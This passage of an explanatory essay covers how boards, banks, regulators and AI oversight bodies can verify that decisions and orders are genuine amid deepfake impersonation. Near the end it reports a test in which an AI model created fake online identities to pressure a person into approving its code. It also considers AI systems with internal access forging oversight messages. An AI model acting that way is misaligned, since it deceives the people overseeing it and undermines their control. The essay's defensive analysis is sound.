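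Since November 2025, however, the UK has required new directors to verify their identity with Companies House, the company registry. Governance Intelligence's *Why US boards should pay attention to the UK's deepfake governance push* (2026) reports that the requirement will eventually extend to people who submit company filings. This makes it harder to register an invented director or file papers under a false name, but it does not establish who has joined a particular board call.

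Under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards of the listed companies it covers should declare whether their material controls are effective, for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. Flegg (2026), in *Deepfakes Are Now a Board-Level Risk & Regulators Are Watching*, writes that these reports must cover deepfake schemes. This is his interpretation, since the provision refers to financial, operational, reporting and compliance controls in general and doesn't mention deepfakes. But if a cloned voice would defeat a company's payment approval process, a board that counts that process as a material control can hardly declare it effective.

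Since September 2025, a large firm can face an unlimited fine if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit the firm or its clients, and the firm had no reasonable procedures to prevent it. A company that loses money to an impostor, as Arup did, is the victim and does not commit this offence. Flegg's warning that large firms face unlimited fines if they fail to prevent deepfake fraud is therefore too broad.

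### One impostor among five directors

Suppose the safety committee is a board committee at a Delaware company, operating under the default rules. Five members appear to join a video call and vote 3 to 2 to license a model to an outside firm. The next day, the company learns that one of the five was an impostor and that the real member knew nothing about the meeting.

Four real members attended, which met the committee's quorum of three, so the result depends on how the impostor voted. The table adds two variations.

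| What happened | Real members taking part | Real votes | Result by the count alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five appear and the impostor votes against | 4 | 3 to 1 | Passes |
| Five appear and the impostor votes in favour | 4 | 2 to 2 | Fails, because two is not a majority of four |
| Three appear, one an impostor, and all vote in favour | 2 | 2 to 0 | Fails for lack of a quorum |
| All five appear to sign a written consent, but one signature is forged | 4 | 4 consents | Fails, because it is not unanimous |

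Even the 3 to 1 vote is open to challenge. Directors are entitled to advance notice of special meetings but not regular ones, as the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corp* (2014) explains. If the impostor diverted the notice, the real member lost the chance to attend. Laster quotes an older ruling in which the court presumed that an absent director might have changed the majority's mind. The impostor may also have influenced the debate.

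The closest precedent also involved a call and a deception. Alex Bäcker, a company's co-founder, tricked a fellow director into joining a board meeting, which gave it a quorum. With his father's vote, Bäcker then dismissed the chief executive and took the job himself. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, notes that the director could have prevented this by staying away. The Delaware Supreme Court (2021) upheld a ruling that the board's actions were invalid in equity, "even if technically legal".

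In that case the deceiver was a director who gained from the deception, whereas in the example it is a stranger, and three real members honestly voted yes. No court appears to have ruled on a board meeting with a synthetic participant. The 3 to 1 decision would probably stand if the impersonated member had received notice of the meeting, but would be much more doubtful otherwise.

English law has no ruling on a deepfaked director. The Companies Act protects decisions by a director whose appointment later proves defective, but in *Morris v Kanssen* (1946) the House of Lords refused to apply an earlier version of this rule to a man whom nobody had validly appointed at all. The same reasoning should exclude an impostor's vote. If that turns a 3 to 2 result into a 2 to 2 tie, the model articles give the chair a casting vote, but a chair who thought the result was 3 to 2 would not have used it.

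Even if the vote failed, the outside firm may be able to enforce the licence under American agency law if the chief executive signed it and the company's own conduct gave the firm good reason to think the chief executive had the power to do so. Invalid shares, by contrast, normally stay invalid even when an innocent person acquires them, Laster explains, but someone who paid for them without knowing of the defect has a defence. Farley had given 20 million of his shares to a company owned by his wife and children, which had no such defence because it had paid nothing for them.

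Delaware law also limits the personal liability of the real committee members if, as directors, they relied in good faith on the company's records and on information from its officers. This protection does not make a decision valid if the vote was lost.

A board can sometimes repair an invalid decision afterwards. Section 204, in the Delaware Code's *Stock Transfers* subchapter, lets it ratify an act that was invalid because of a "failure of authorization". The board passes a resolution that identifies the act, its date and what went wrong. The resolution needs the quorum and votes that the act would require now, or those required originally if they were stricter. The act is then treated as valid from its original date, and anyone who objects generally has 120 days to sue.

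Under section 205, the company, a director or a shareholder can instead ask the Court of Chancery to validate the act. The court may consider whether the people involved believed they were following the rules, whether others relied on the act and who would be harmed.

Laster held that a missing quorum can be repaired in this way but that a rejected proposal cannot. The meeting with two real members can therefore be repaired. The 2 to 2 vote is harder to classify. Two real members opposed the licence, so it never had a majority, but everyone at the time believed that it had passed. No court appears to have decided whether such a vote counts as a rejection. The committee can avoid the question for future actions by voting again, but the validity of anything the company did in the meantime remains in doubt.

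If all five directors were impersonated, there would be nothing to ratify under section 204 of the Delaware General Corporation Law. Vice Chancellor Laster required a real attempt to exercise the company's power, and wrote that a "random usurper" could not meet that standard.

### Agreed security procedures for payments

Company law mostly settles disputes about authenticity after the event, whereas American payment law encourages the parties to agree beforehand how to authenticate a payment order. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, governs most business wire transfers. It defines a security procedure as one that a bank and its customer agree to use to verify that a payment order is the customer's, or to detect errors in it.

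Codes, encryption and callbacks qualify. Comparing a signature with a specimen does not qualify by itself. Under amendments proposed in 2022, which many states have adopted, requiring orders to come from a known email address or telephone number does not qualify by itself either.

Article 4A allocates the loss from a payment as follows:

1. If the customer authorised the order, the customer bears the loss.
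2. If the customer did not, the bank normally has to refund the money.
3. The loss shifts to the customer if the agreed procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. The bank must also have obeyed any written limits that the customer set.
4. The loss shifts back to the bank if the customer proves that the thief was neither someone it had entrusted with payments nor someone who got in through its systems or through information from a source it controlled.

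A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable by looking at the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use. A customer who refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by orders sent under a weaker one can't later argue that the weaker one was unreasonable.

In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), the bank had set its system to ask security questions on every payment above one dollar, which gave malware more chances to record the answers. The appeals court found the bank's procedure commercially unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), thieves took $440,000 from a customer that had declined a rule requiring two people to approve each wire, and the appeals court held that the customer bore the loss.

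A developer could apply the principle to releases. Its policy would state exactly which checks the engineer has to make, and would protect an engineer who made them in good faith and was still deceived. The protection would not cover an engineer who skipped them to please a caller, which gives engineers a personal reason to insist on the checks.

### Real orders obtained by deception

Article 4A does not protect a company whose real treasurer sends a wire after a fake call, because the company authorised the order. English law is similar under *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023). Fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She instructed the bank herself and later argued that it should have stopped the payments.

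The UK Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's valid instructions promptly. The court explained that a bank must hold back when it has reason to believe that an agent, such as a company director, is defrauding the customer, because a dishonest agent has no authority to give the instruction. Philipp had no agent, and her own authority was not in doubt. The court let her pursue a separate claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

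Under this reasoning, a bank may have to stop a corrupt finance director from emptying the company's account. But if an AI impersonation of the chief executive deceives an honest finance director, the director's instruction to the bank is probably valid and the company bears the loss. The company therefore has less legal protection when an impostor deceives its honest staff than when a forger sends orders directly to the bank. UK banks generally have to refund payments that the customer did not authorise, though larger businesses can contract out of parts of those rules.

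Since October 2024, British payment rules have required banks to reimburse individuals, very small businesses and small charities up to £85,000 when they are deceived into making a payment. The sending and receiving banks share the cost equally. The rules cover only payments within the UK, so they would not have helped Philipp. They also do not help companies large enough to have a treasury department, the kind that executive impersonators usually target.

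### An authentication rule in the bylaws

Company law doesn't require directors to prove their identity, but a company could require it in its bylaws. Delaware permits this because its rules on remote meetings and written consents apply "unless otherwise restricted" by the certificate of incorporation or bylaws. Under section 116, however, a bylaw can limit electronic signatures only by expressly restricting or prohibiting them. A bylaw that barred electronic consents without a signature from an enrolled key should therefore work, but a typed name would still be valid under one that only required directors to sign "securely."

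Such a rule gives staff a definite test. If the company also sends it to the firms it deals with, those firms will find it harder to claim they relied in good faith on a telephone call.

The main objection to the authentication rule is that it could invalidate a genuine decision. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains When Actions Are Void* summarises a 2013 ruling that meetings called in breach of the bylaws or certificate are void, while those merely called unfairly can be ratified. The ruling concerned how a board calls a meeting, so a court might treat a breach of an authentication rule differently. But suppose a network failure stops three committee members from using their tokens, and they agree by telephone to halt a dangerous model. Someone could argue that their order is void, even though they are the real members and have a quorum.

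Delaware law has become more forgiving since that ruling. Section 204, which took effect in 2014, lets boards repair even void acts, but the engineer can't know that night whether the board will later do so. Companies may also adopt emergency bylaws, which apply during an attack, a nuclear disaster, an epidemic or an "other similar emergency condition". A dangerous AI model might or might not qualify, and a few broken tokens almost certainly would not.

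Careful drafting removes most of the problem by making authentication a condition for carrying out a decision instead of a condition for its validity. For example:

Nobody may carry out a release until the release system has verified three members' signatures. A missing signature delays the release but does not invalidate the committee's vote. This rule does not apply to an order to halt a model.

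With this wording, a forged approval triggers nothing, a real approval remains valid despite a technical failure, and an emergency stop takes effect at once. The stricter version makes sense only for publishing a model's weights. If the bylaws let the committee approve publication only at a signing ceremony, a genuine but irregular approval may be void, and the company loses some time.

The rule must also apply to any attempt to amend it. Otherwise, a majority on a doubtful call could repeal it and then vote without it. In the Bäcker case, according to the trial opinion published by Delaware Courts, the new majority amended the bylaws during the disputed call.

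## Official orders and announcements, forged or doubted

Directors usually know one another, but most people who act on a public authority's decisions have never met its officials. A trader who reads a regulator's announcement, or an AI developer that receives a ministry's order, may not know what the responsible official looks or sounds like. A forger can therefore often succeed with just the authority's account, email address or letterhead, and rarely needs a convincing face or voice.

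### The false bitcoin announcement

In January 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was about to decide whether to allow exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. At 16:11 on 9 January, a post on its official X account falsely announced that it had approved them.

The attackers took over the account with a SIM swap, the trick that can also defeat a callback. The Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account* describes the steps, none of which required AI:

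1. Eric Council printed a false identity card in the name of the person who held the account's telephone number.
2. He took it to an AT&T shop in Huntsville, Alabama, invented a reason for needing a new SIM card, and left with one for that number.
3. He put the card in a newly bought iPhone and received the codes for resetting the account's password.
4. He sent the codes to his accomplices, and one of them logged in and published the announcement.
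5. He took the iPhone back to the shop for a refund.

An extra login check might have stopped the attackers if it didn't rely on the same phone number. According to the SEC's (2024) timeline, X had switched this check off in July 2023 at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble getting into the account. It stayed off until after the attack.

Fifteen minutes after the false post, staff denied it from the X account of the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler. Until staff deleted the false post, two official accounts contradicted each other, and readers couldn't tell from the posts which one the attackers controlled. Fortune (2025) reports that the price of bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, then dropped to around $45,200 after the denial. Someone who bought at the peak and sold after the denial would have lost almost 6%.

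The SEC did approve the funds the day after the attackers announced the approval. An expected decision is a good one to forge because readers have little reason to check it.

The SEC publishes approvals of this kind first on its website and then in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. It doesn't use social media to make its actions public. A trader who knew this could have looked for the order on the website at 16:12, found nothing and waited.

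Council pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit aggravated identity theft. In May 2025, a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $50,000, roughly what he admitted receiving for SIM swaps.

### Forged emergency data requests

Police can send an online service an emergency data request to obtain information about a user when there is no time to get a subpoena, as SecurityWeek explains. Criminals forge these requests to get people's names, telephone numbers and other private details. Thousands of people saw the false bitcoin post, and the SEC soon corrected it, but a forged data request goes to a single company, so the police force named in it may never find out.

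People who forge emergency data requests often send them from hacked government email accounts, so checking the sender's address doesn't expose them. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) lists offers from criminal forums. One seller advertised government email accounts and stolen subpoenas, and offered to guide buyers through making a request. Another claimed to control government accounts from more than 25 countries, and a third taught the method for $100. PYMNTS's *FBI Alerts Companies About Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* notes reports of the practice from 2022.

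The FBI describes only one company's response, PayPal's. The forger cited a treaty under which countries help with each other's investigations, and claimed to be working on a child trafficking case. The request included a case number and a legal code, but PayPal refused it. The FBI did not report what made PayPal suspicious or how many other companies handed over data, so this evidence has the same gap as the record of payment fraud.

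Some of the forged requests included a warning that somebody would suffer greatly or die unless the company replied immediately. The same warning might be true in a real request, so these requests are harder to judge than payments. If a company considers exposing a user to a criminal exactly as bad as refusing real police, the earlier formula gives a required confidence of 50%. A company that acted at that level could be wrong almost half the time. Spending ten minutes raising its confidence would be much better, unless the emergency can't wait that long.

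The FBI advises companies to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check that the legal codes suit the country the request comes from. These checks catch careless forgers, but a genuine subpoena that had been stolen would pass them. The FBI also recommends contacting the sender and the originating authority if a request seems suspicious. As with any callback, the company should call the authority on a number it found itself. A well-made forgery may not seem suspicious, which is a reason to call every time. The company can then send the data to an address it already has on file instead of replying to the message.

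### Messages from senior officials

In mid-June 2025, somebody created an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department believed the impostor wanted access to information or accounts. In July, Goldman (2025) reported no public evidence that the messages had fooled anyone.

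A foreign minister had some reason to find a Signal message plausible. Three months earlier, a journalist had accidentally joined a Signal group in which Rubio and other senior officials discussed plans for military strikes. Officials who conduct serious business in an informal channel make it easier for an impostor to pose as them there.

The Rubio messages resembled a wider campaign. In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voices. Seven months later, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) dated the start of this activity to 2023, more than a year before the May warning. The impostors had posed as White House, cabinet and state officials and members of Congress, and also approached officials' relatives and friends.

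According to the FBI, the impostor usually starts with a text message, briefly discusses something the victim knows about, and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app. There the impostor may offer a meeting with the president, mention a seat on a company's board, or ask for money or a copy of a passport. The impostor may also ask for an authentication code that gives access to the victim's contact list. The impostor can then approach those contacts and may seem to be somebody they trust.

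The FBI advises recipients to find a number for the official independently and call it. It also tells them to listen closely to tone and word choice, although it warns in the same alert that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) also suggests listening for a flat tone or choppy sentences. Listening for flaws is less reliable than calling back, because clones often passed as real in the experiments described earlier. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, reaches the same conclusion about video, writing that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate".

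Unlike most victims of fraud, a foreign minister can also ask their own embassy in Washington to call the State Department to check. The impostor would then have to deceive the embassy's staff as well.

### The liar's dividend

In 2019, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of falsely calling real evidence fake. This tactic works only on people who know that convincing forgeries exist, so public warnings about deepfakes can make false denials more believable.

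Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, measured the effect in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real politician making an insensitive or embarrassing remark. The researchers used four such politicians, two from each main party, and randomly assigned how the politician responded. In most of the experiments, there were three possibilities:

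- The politician gave no response.
- The politician called the report fake and stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more.
- The politician called the report fake and blamed political opponents.

The researchers wrote these responses themselves. They then asked participants whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

When the report was in writing, stressing uncertainty raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations compared with not responding, and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response were unwilling to support the politician, and either claim reduced this to 32% to 34%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

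Politicians mostly gained nothing by calling a video fake. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, when politicians blamed their opponents in November 2022. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen to 8%, from 22% in the first experiment. An election had also just taken place, so the researchers couldn't tell which change mattered. Video may now offer less protection against such claims, because fakes have improved a great deal since 2022 and more people know they have.

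Calling a story fake also gained politicians only slightly more support than simply denying it (0.06 standard deviations), a difference that could be chance. Politicians were denying true stories long before deepfakes, and much of the benefit of calling a story fake may come from the denial itself. In a further experiment, the same researchers found that fact-checking can eliminate the gain.

These experiments measured support for politicians, not willingness to obey an order. A factory manager ordered by an inspector to stop production has money at stake and may look for any excuse to doubt the order. But the manager can phone the inspectorate, while the survey participants had no way to check anything.

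A false denial can also fail. In 2023, someone leaked a recording of the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two others. Ardol said AI had produced it, but investigations found that it was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) examined 105 of the most-liked replies to his announcement. About 91% distrusted his claim and 2% believed it. The most common reason for distrust was that the recording's overlapping voices and insider jokes were too complex for AI. This argument was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now.

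Mohamed also studied the most-liked replies on X to a fake recording that circulated in March 2024, in which Sudan's army chief seemed to discuss attacking civilians and moving soldiers into their homes. Of 106 replies, 82% expressed distrust and 9% accepted the story. Only about a tenth of the reasons for distrust concerned AI, while 37% concerned the person who had posted the recording. Some people accepted the recording as real and defended the orders in it. These replies don't represent Sudanese opinion, but they suggest that many people reject a forgery because they dislike its source, a habit that won't help them when the forger is somebody they trust.

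### The president of Gabon's New Year address

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, went abroad for medical treatment in October 2018 and did not appear in public for weeks. Some people thought he was dead. On 9 December, the vice-president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke, and on 31 December the government released a video of his customary New Year address.

Bongo looked stiff in the video, and his eyes seemed to move out of step with his jaw. According to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the usual rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run for president against Bongo, called the video a deepfake. About a week after its release, soldiers seized a radio station and called on the public to rise up, but their coup failed.

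Experts who looked at the video in early 2019 said they couldn't be certain whether it was fake. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, told Mother Jones that "something doesn't look right", while Deeptrace Labs, a company that detected fake videos, believed it was not a deepfake. MIT Technology Review reported that later forensic analysis never found any alteration. This does not prove that the video was authentic, but there are ordinary explanations for how Bongo looked. Gizmodo's *‘Deepfake’ Claims Helped Lead to a Coup in Gabon* suggests the stroke, and MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* suggests poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery.

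People often cite the case as one in which a false claim of a deepfake helped cause a coup attempt, as Schiff and colleagues and Gizmodo do. *Gabon*, by Internet Without Borders, the digital rights group that brought the case to Mother Jones, calls the video itself one of the triggers. According to Mother Jones, the soldiers cited the video's strangeness as proof that something was wrong with the president. They could have made that argument without believing the video was a deepfake, because a real video of a visibly ill president would have supported it equally well. The evidence that the video contributed to the coup attempt is therefore stronger than the evidence that the deepfake theory did.

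Authenticating the video would not have ended the dispute either, because even a perfect test could not have shown that Bongo was well enough to govern. Under Gabon's constitution, if the president was unfit to govern, the head of the senate had to take over and an election had to follow within 60 days.

### Making an official act checkable

An authority can give outsiders several ways to check its decisions. They prove different things and suit different people.

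| Method | What it proves | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official register: a public list of the authority's acts | The authority published this text on this date | Anyone who knows where to look | It can't openly list confidential acts |
| Signed publication: a document with the authority's digital signature | Someone used the authority's key on this exact text | Anyone with suitable software and a reliable copy of the public key | A withdrawn document still verifies |
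| Known contact point: a published number or office that answers enquiries | Somebody at the authority confirms this particular request | Companies, embassies and other authorities | It can't answer millions of people at once |
| Content credentials: signed information attached to a picture, video or recording | Which device, program or publisher signed the file, and whether anyone has changed it since | Anyone whose software displays them | Copying or uploading a file can remove them |

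A register can answer both kinds of error. If someone forges an order, the order is missing from the list, and if someone calls a genuine order fake, anyone can find it there. How well it does each job depends on two probabilities. Let *r* be the chance that a genuine act is in the register by the time a reader looks, and *f* the chance that an attacker manages to insert a forged one. If the reader starts with a probability *p* that the act is genuine, then after finding it in the register the probability is

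*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

and after failing to find it the probability is

*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

The table uses invented figures and a reader who is 50% sure at the start.

| Register | *r* | *f* | Genuine, if listed | Genuine, if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and secure | 99% | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| Secure but often late | 50% | 1% | 98% | 34% |
| Prompt but easy to alter | 99% | 20% | 83% | 1% |

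A register that lists acts late is still good for refuting false claims that a real act is fake, because any act that appears in it is almost certainly genuine. But it is poor for exposing forgeries, since a missing act may just be waiting for publication. If attackers can easily alter a register, unlisted forgeries still stand out, but someone who dislikes a listed order can plausibly claim that hackers added it.

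Because the SEC's rule is to publish on its website first, an order's absence from the site is strong evidence of a forgery. An authority that sometimes announces decisions on social media and updates its website the next morning loses this check. Publishing the order again in a separate journal, as the SEC does, makes tampering harder because an attacker would have to alter both copies. But the journal appears later, so it can't help somebody who has to decide within minutes.

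Publishing an emergency data request might alert a suspect. Police could instead compute a digest from the request and a random number, post the digest on a public list, and send the number only to the company receiving the request. The company would compute the digest itself and look for it on the list. Other readers would learn only that the police had made a request. To forge a request, a thief who had broken into an officer's mailbox would also have to break into the system that publishes the list.

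Pictures and recordings are harder to authenticate. In October 2026, a video spread online of an officer helping a bear free her cub from a road barrier. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reports that a checking tool found a hidden watermark, indicating that the video was made with OpenAI's tools. Such a watermark is good evidence that a video is synthetic, but its absence proves little, because a forger can use a tool that doesn't add one. The absence of an authority's own content credentials is informative only if the authority attaches them to every video it releases and the platform preserves them.

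Credentials also don't show that a video depicts something real. Mohamed describes an AI-generated video that Sudan's ruling Sovereign Council distributed through its official accounts. If the council had signed it, the signature would have been valid.

A register of official acts couldn't have settled the dispute over the leaked recording of Ardol, because the conversation was private. In such cases, an authority or politician can at most make a denial specific enough to check. On 21 October 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of recent riots. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he didn't identify the images, so nobody could test his claim, and people could use it to dismiss real footage. The SEC's correction did identify the false post, which anyone could compare with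 the list of actions on the SEC's website.

### When people suspect the authority itself

All these methods help an authority show that it published something, but they help little when people suspect the authority of lying. Nobody doubted that Gabon's government had released Bongo's address, so the government's signature on the video would not have convinced doubters that it was real.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) traces how the rumours grew. After he gave a video press briefing on 12 March, people circulated a screenshot in which he seemed to have six fingers, and claimed that the briefing was AI-generated. The full video showed five fingers on each hand throughout. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, reports that the chatbot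 Grok nevertheless told users that the hand had six, and that each new proof of life led to more accusations of faking.

On 13 March, a forged screenshot of a post by the prime minister's office added to the confusion. It said that his status was unconfirmed and that efforts to contact him were under way. The post did not appear on the office's real account, though the office had published something else there that day. Checking the account was enough to expose the forgery, but not to reassure people who believed that the government was hiding a death.

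Forensic tests didn't settle the matter either. Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café, and a detection company that Farid co-founded found no sign of AI in it, but two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analysed his videos. Better evidence came from outside the government. The café published its own photographs of the visit, and pictures taken there the year before showed the same beams and shelves. On 17 March, the US ambassador appeared with Netanyahu on camera. A sceptic could distrust an ally's ambassador or call that video fake too, but a false story would now have required the café's staff and the ambassador to take part.

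An authority can't easily find such witnesses once a rumour has started, so it should arrange them before an important announcement. They would have to be in the room, and they should be people who would say so publicly if something were wrong. For instance, reporters from rival outlets could watch a minister sign an order, or an opposition member could attend a sick president's address.

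## Decisions of the bodies that oversee AI developers

The safety committee in the running example is fictional, but real AI developers answer to similar bodies. An oversight body is a board, trust, committee or public authority with power over what an AI developer may do. Knowing exactly what each body can decide is useful because an order outside its powers is defective, no matter who gave it.

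### Who can decide what

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with five trustees. The trust's rules are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned stock market listing, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It doesn't vote on other matters that go to shareholders.

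As described, the trust chooses most of the board and the board runs the company. A trustee who phoned an engineer to order a release would exceed the trust's powers, even if the voice was real. A forged notice that the trust had removed a director would be harder to dismiss. If the company believed it, a real director might miss a vote, and the result could be challenged.

The filing also creates a single share for the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders can't agree how to use it, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Wrongly rejecting one founder's vote as a forgery could therefore change the outcome. Suppose "most" means four of the seven, exactly four founders favour a proposal, and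 70% of the public's votes oppose it. The proposal gets about 65% of the total (50.1 + 0.3 × 49.9). Without one of those four founders' votes, the share's votes would split like the public's, and support would fall to 30%.

The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, so forged resignations would make it lapse only if they went unnoticed for that long. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so anyone acting on a trust decision should check that it has not been overruled.

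OpenAI's four-person Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe (Fortune, 2025). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. He isn't on the company's own board but may attend all its meetings, according to SecurityWeek. He could therefore tell an engineer what that board had decided, though he can't vote on its decisions.

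The committee is one of several checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, use by staff and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions to move a model forward, and the committee oversees those decisions. Access to unreleased weights has separate controls, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists as encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed logs.

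California and Delaware gained some influence over OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, counts 20 concessions that the states' attorneys general obtained. The one it considers most important requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. Authentication can't show whether a director obeyed this rule, because the rule concerns the director's reasons. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If somebody told OpenAI's staff that its Safety and Security Committee had lost its power over releases, the company's lawyers could check whether OpenAI had given this notice.

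The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has more direct powers under the European Union's AI Act. It can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before asking for such measures, so an unexpected call at night demanding a withdrawal would be unusual. A genuine request about OpenAI's most capable general-purpose models should also go to OpenAI Ireland, which provides them in the EU, and not to an engineer in San Francisco.

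California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but not to get approval for a release. In August 2026, members of Congress were still trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), so anyone who receives a supposed federal shutdown order should ask which law authorizes it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but is a research body, not a regulator, so a genuine message from it should be a warning or a finding rather than a command.

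Developers have published much less about how staff check that an oversight decision is genuine. OpenAI's framework mentions approval by several people for access to model weights, but does not specify how many people or how staff confirm an instruction from the safety committee. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026), noted in early October that the agreement governing Anthropic's trust was not public. Outsiders therefore could not consult it to learn how the trustees vote or how the company authenticates their votes.

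Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing the trustees' telephone numbers would help an impostor. But a developer could disclose how many people must approve a decision and what kind of proof staff need without making the approvals or the proof easier to forge. Outsiders could then judge whether these rules were strong enough, and employees could cite the rules when a caller told them to hurry.

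### The argument for special protection

Boards and finance departments already face impersonation, so it isn't obvious that AI oversight needs anything extra. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. A few people hold the power to decide.
2. They often decide at a distance.
3. The company they oversee may run the channels they use.
4. Nobody can undo some of the decisions.
5. The impostor could be an AI system.
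6. Forged oversight decisions therefore deserve stronger protection than most corporate decisions receive.

Both bodies are small. Anthropic's trust had four serving trustees at the time of the filing, and OpenAI's committee has four members. Under Delaware's default rules for board committees, four members could act with three present and two in favour, although an organisation can require more. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each member's approval, the attacker compromises at least two of the four 1.4% of the time, and at least three 0.05% of the time. The number of approvals required therefore matters a great deal. Small size also has an advantage, because a company can enrol four people's keys in person in one afternoon.

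Whether these people decide remotely is harder to establish. The trustees have careers elsewhere. Lichtenberg lists the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They probably hold at least some discussions by video, though they could meet in person for important votes. Some have also spoken in public for years, so there are plenty of recordings from which to clone their voices. All of this applies equally to the directors of any large company.

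A more distinctive problem is that an oversight body may have to overrule the company while using an email account, laptop and meeting software that the company administers. A finance director and a payments clerk, by contrast, both work for the company whose money they protect. The oversight body's dependence can be dangerous even if the company is honest, because an intruder with administrator access could read the members' messages, alter a resolution or send a false one. A manager who disliked a genuine order could also delay it or claim that it was fake.

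AI models may have access to these channels too. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's staff use new models outside the isolated research environment before public release, and at that stage the models can reach the company's Slack, source code and internal infrastructure. The company monitors all of this use, but a Slack message in a committee member's name is still weak evidence that the member sent it when people and programs with so much access could have done so. The committee can remedy this fairly cheaply by having its own accounts with an outside provider, its own secretary and a contact list that the company can read but not edit. Public authorities already have separate systems, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to them.

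Only a few decisions are irreversible, chiefly those that let model weights leave the company. A developer that pauses training loses time and money but can resume. Releasing a model on the developer's own servers isn't completely reversible, because during one night online people could get harmful help from the model or collect its answers to train a copy (distillation).

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a model under test had created fake online identities to pressure a person into approving its code, which is evidence that an impostor might be an AI system. Posing as a named committee member is harder than inventing an identity, because staff can telephone the real member to check. But the finding means staff can't assume that someone who knows an internal project in detail must be a colleague, or that several accounts expressing the same view must belong to different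 people.

These points support stronger protection for a short list of decisions and for the channels used to communicate them. They don't show that an attack on an oversight body is likely, and they don't justify a signing ceremony for every software update.

### Objections

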